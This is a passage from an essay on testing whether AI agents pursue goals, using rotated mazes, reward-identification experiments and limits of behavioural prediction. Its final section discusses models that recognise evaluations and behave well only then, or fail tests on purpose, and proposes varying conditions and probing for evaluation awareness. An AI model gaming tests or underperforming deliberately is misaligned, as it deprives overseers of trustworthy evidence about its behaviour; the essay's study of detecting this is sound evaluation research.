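It is tempting to multiply the odds by 3 again for each further rotation or reflection. That would be right only if passing one test made a heuristic no more likely to pass the next. Suppose instead that a fifth of heuristics share all eight symmetries of the square and always pass, while the rest pass each test by luck one time in eight. The share that passes the first test is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, as before. The share that passes two is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 0.21, and however many tests follow, it never falls below 0.2.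 Suppose also that the same 90% of agents with the goal pass every time, because the other 10% lack the ability. The probability of the goal is then:

| Symmetries passed | If each pass triples the odds | If the same heuristics keep passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.9995 | 0.82 |

After the third test, almost all the remaining heuristics are ones that no symmetry of the square can expose, so a maze with a dead end would be more useful than another rotated or reflected one. If 80% of the remaining agents with the goal solve it and 10% of the remaining heuristics do, solving it raises the odds that an agent has the goal from 4.5 to 1 to 36 to 1, and the probability from 0.82 to 0.97. This is true even though the dead end is harder than the rotated mazes for agents with the goal.

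Starting from even odds is a choice, one that Orseau and colleagues also make when they give "agent" and "device" equal weight. Their calculation can identify some heuristics without transforming the environment. When an object on their grid turned at each wall, the probability of "device" rounded to 1. When an object went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured "agent" by more than 900 to 1. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent.

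These verdicts depend on which goals and devices the calculation compares. The only possible goals were four balloons, and the devices could respond only to their last move and the square in front of them. A distance-reducer responds to the goal's position, so it is not among those devices, and in open space it would look like an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds.

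### Which goal?

Even if an agent clearly pursues something, the experimenter still has to find out what. Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen environments can identify the reward function of an agent that always acts optimally. Their ideal experimenter can connect any square to any other. On a board of 64 squares, the procedure could go like this:

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent choose, in each, between staying and moving to the partner square. Its choice reveals which of the two it values more. One environment compares 32 pairs, and the preferred squares go through to the next, so six environments find the most valued square.
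2. Find the least valued square in the same way, with six more.
3. In every other square, let the agent choose between staying and a lottery that leads to the best square with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If it stays when p is 0.5, the square is worth at least half as much as the best one, on a scale where the worst is 0. The next lottery can then use 0.75. Seven rounds narrow each value to a range of 1/128.

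That makes 19 environments, and the number grows only logarithmically with the number of squares. No experiment can rule out that the agent values all squares equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

In practice, experimenters can usually only move walls. In Amin and Singh's simulations, where the largest reward was 10, the error was 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen to eliminate as many reward functions as possible, and at least 0.97 after 25 randomly generated mazes.

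Rotated copies are much less useful for this purpose. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Let M be the matrix that moves each square's entry to its new place after a quarter-turn. If the agent is equivariant, each transition matrix P becomes MPM⁻¹. If the rewards turn with the maze, as they do when they belong to the cheese or the red mark, R becomes MR. The left-hand side is then M times what it was before, which is the same list of numbers in a different order. Every such reward function that fitted the original maze also fits the copy.

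The first copy can still rule out rewards attached to fixed places, such as the top-right corner. Once the experimenter knows that the agent is equivariant, its behaviour in further copies is predictable, so it provides no new evidence.

Arghal and colleagues object that identifying a reward function this way requires an agent that sees everything, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, which language models are unlikely to do. This is a good reason not to expect a complete list of a model's values. Weaker assumptions are enough if the experiment only tests whether the model seeks the cheese or the mark, because the two goals lead to clearly different routes once the cheese and the mark are apart.

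### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

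Two causal models fit everything the AI has observed. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An AI that wants its patients to recover would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second, and we can't tell from its past choices which one it learned. The data narrow the AI's possible estimates of B's advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range still allows either choice.

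A proxy goal makes prediction harder. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we don't know how the proxy relates to recovery, past behaviour doesn't rule out any value.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the AI in more environments, each with different variables held fixed, gives tighter limits. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any choice.

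This is less of a problem for a rotated maze, because the agent sees the whole new layout and, if it can read the maze, has little left to be wrong about. It becomes a problem again when someone uses success in mazes to predict what a model will do in an office or a hospital, where it cannot see some consequences of its actions.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that animals' drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are fairly well known, so researchers can work out animals' beliefs from their actions. Cheng relied on this to interpret his rats' digging errors. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs may be uncertain, so a wrong turn could come from either.

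### Is there a fact about what the agent wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because goals can always be more specific. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later? They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. Rotating the maze doesn't help distinguish them, since it leaves the cheese unchanged.

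Each of these questions has its own test, though. The experimenter can replace the cheese with another kind, or make the mouse wait before eating. The observer chooses which differences are worth testing, but the result depends on what the mouse does. For example, a corner-seeking mouse in the turned maze goes to the empty corner regardless of who is watching.

Some of the observer's choices also make no difference. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives the same score whether cheese is worth 1 or 2. They designed it this way because a simpler measure, which fixes the agent's assumed competence in advance, would give the same mouse a higher score for goal-directedness when the cheese is worth 2. Once the experimenter has chosen the variables and the candidate goal, the score depends only on the policy and the environment.

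Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it, though they concede that the choice of classifier may explain the failure. Their result also concerns raw weights. Most probes read activations instead, and Arghal and colleagues decoded rough maps of the maze from those.

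They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This is close to Dennett's view, which is roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more realist conclusion from the same starting point, namely that if we can't adequately explain a system without ascribing agency to it, we have good evidence that it really is an agent. The two sides disagree about what a goal is, but both judge a proposed goal by how well it explains and predicts behaviour, so both have the same reason to test it by moving the cheese.

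### An agent that recognises the test

The argument also assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a different goal might behave as intended, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves its own ends. Rotating the maze doesn't prevent this. If a model recognises a test by its grid of symbols and request for a single move, it can recognise the rotated copy too, because both signs remain after rotation, just as the red mark stays with the cheese.

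A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may pass as often as one that has the intended goal. If so, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and passing on more rotated copies won't change the odds. Deliberate failure similarly undermines the reverse argument, from changed behaviour to the absence of the goal. Everitt and colleagues' method could miss such failure if the model also deliberately underperforms on the separate parts of the task.

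Project Telos suggests systematically varying the evaluation conditions and probing the model's activations for signs of evaluation awareness. For a maze, the experimenter could keep the layout and change everything else, for example by presenting it as a warehouse where the model has to direct a delivery cart.
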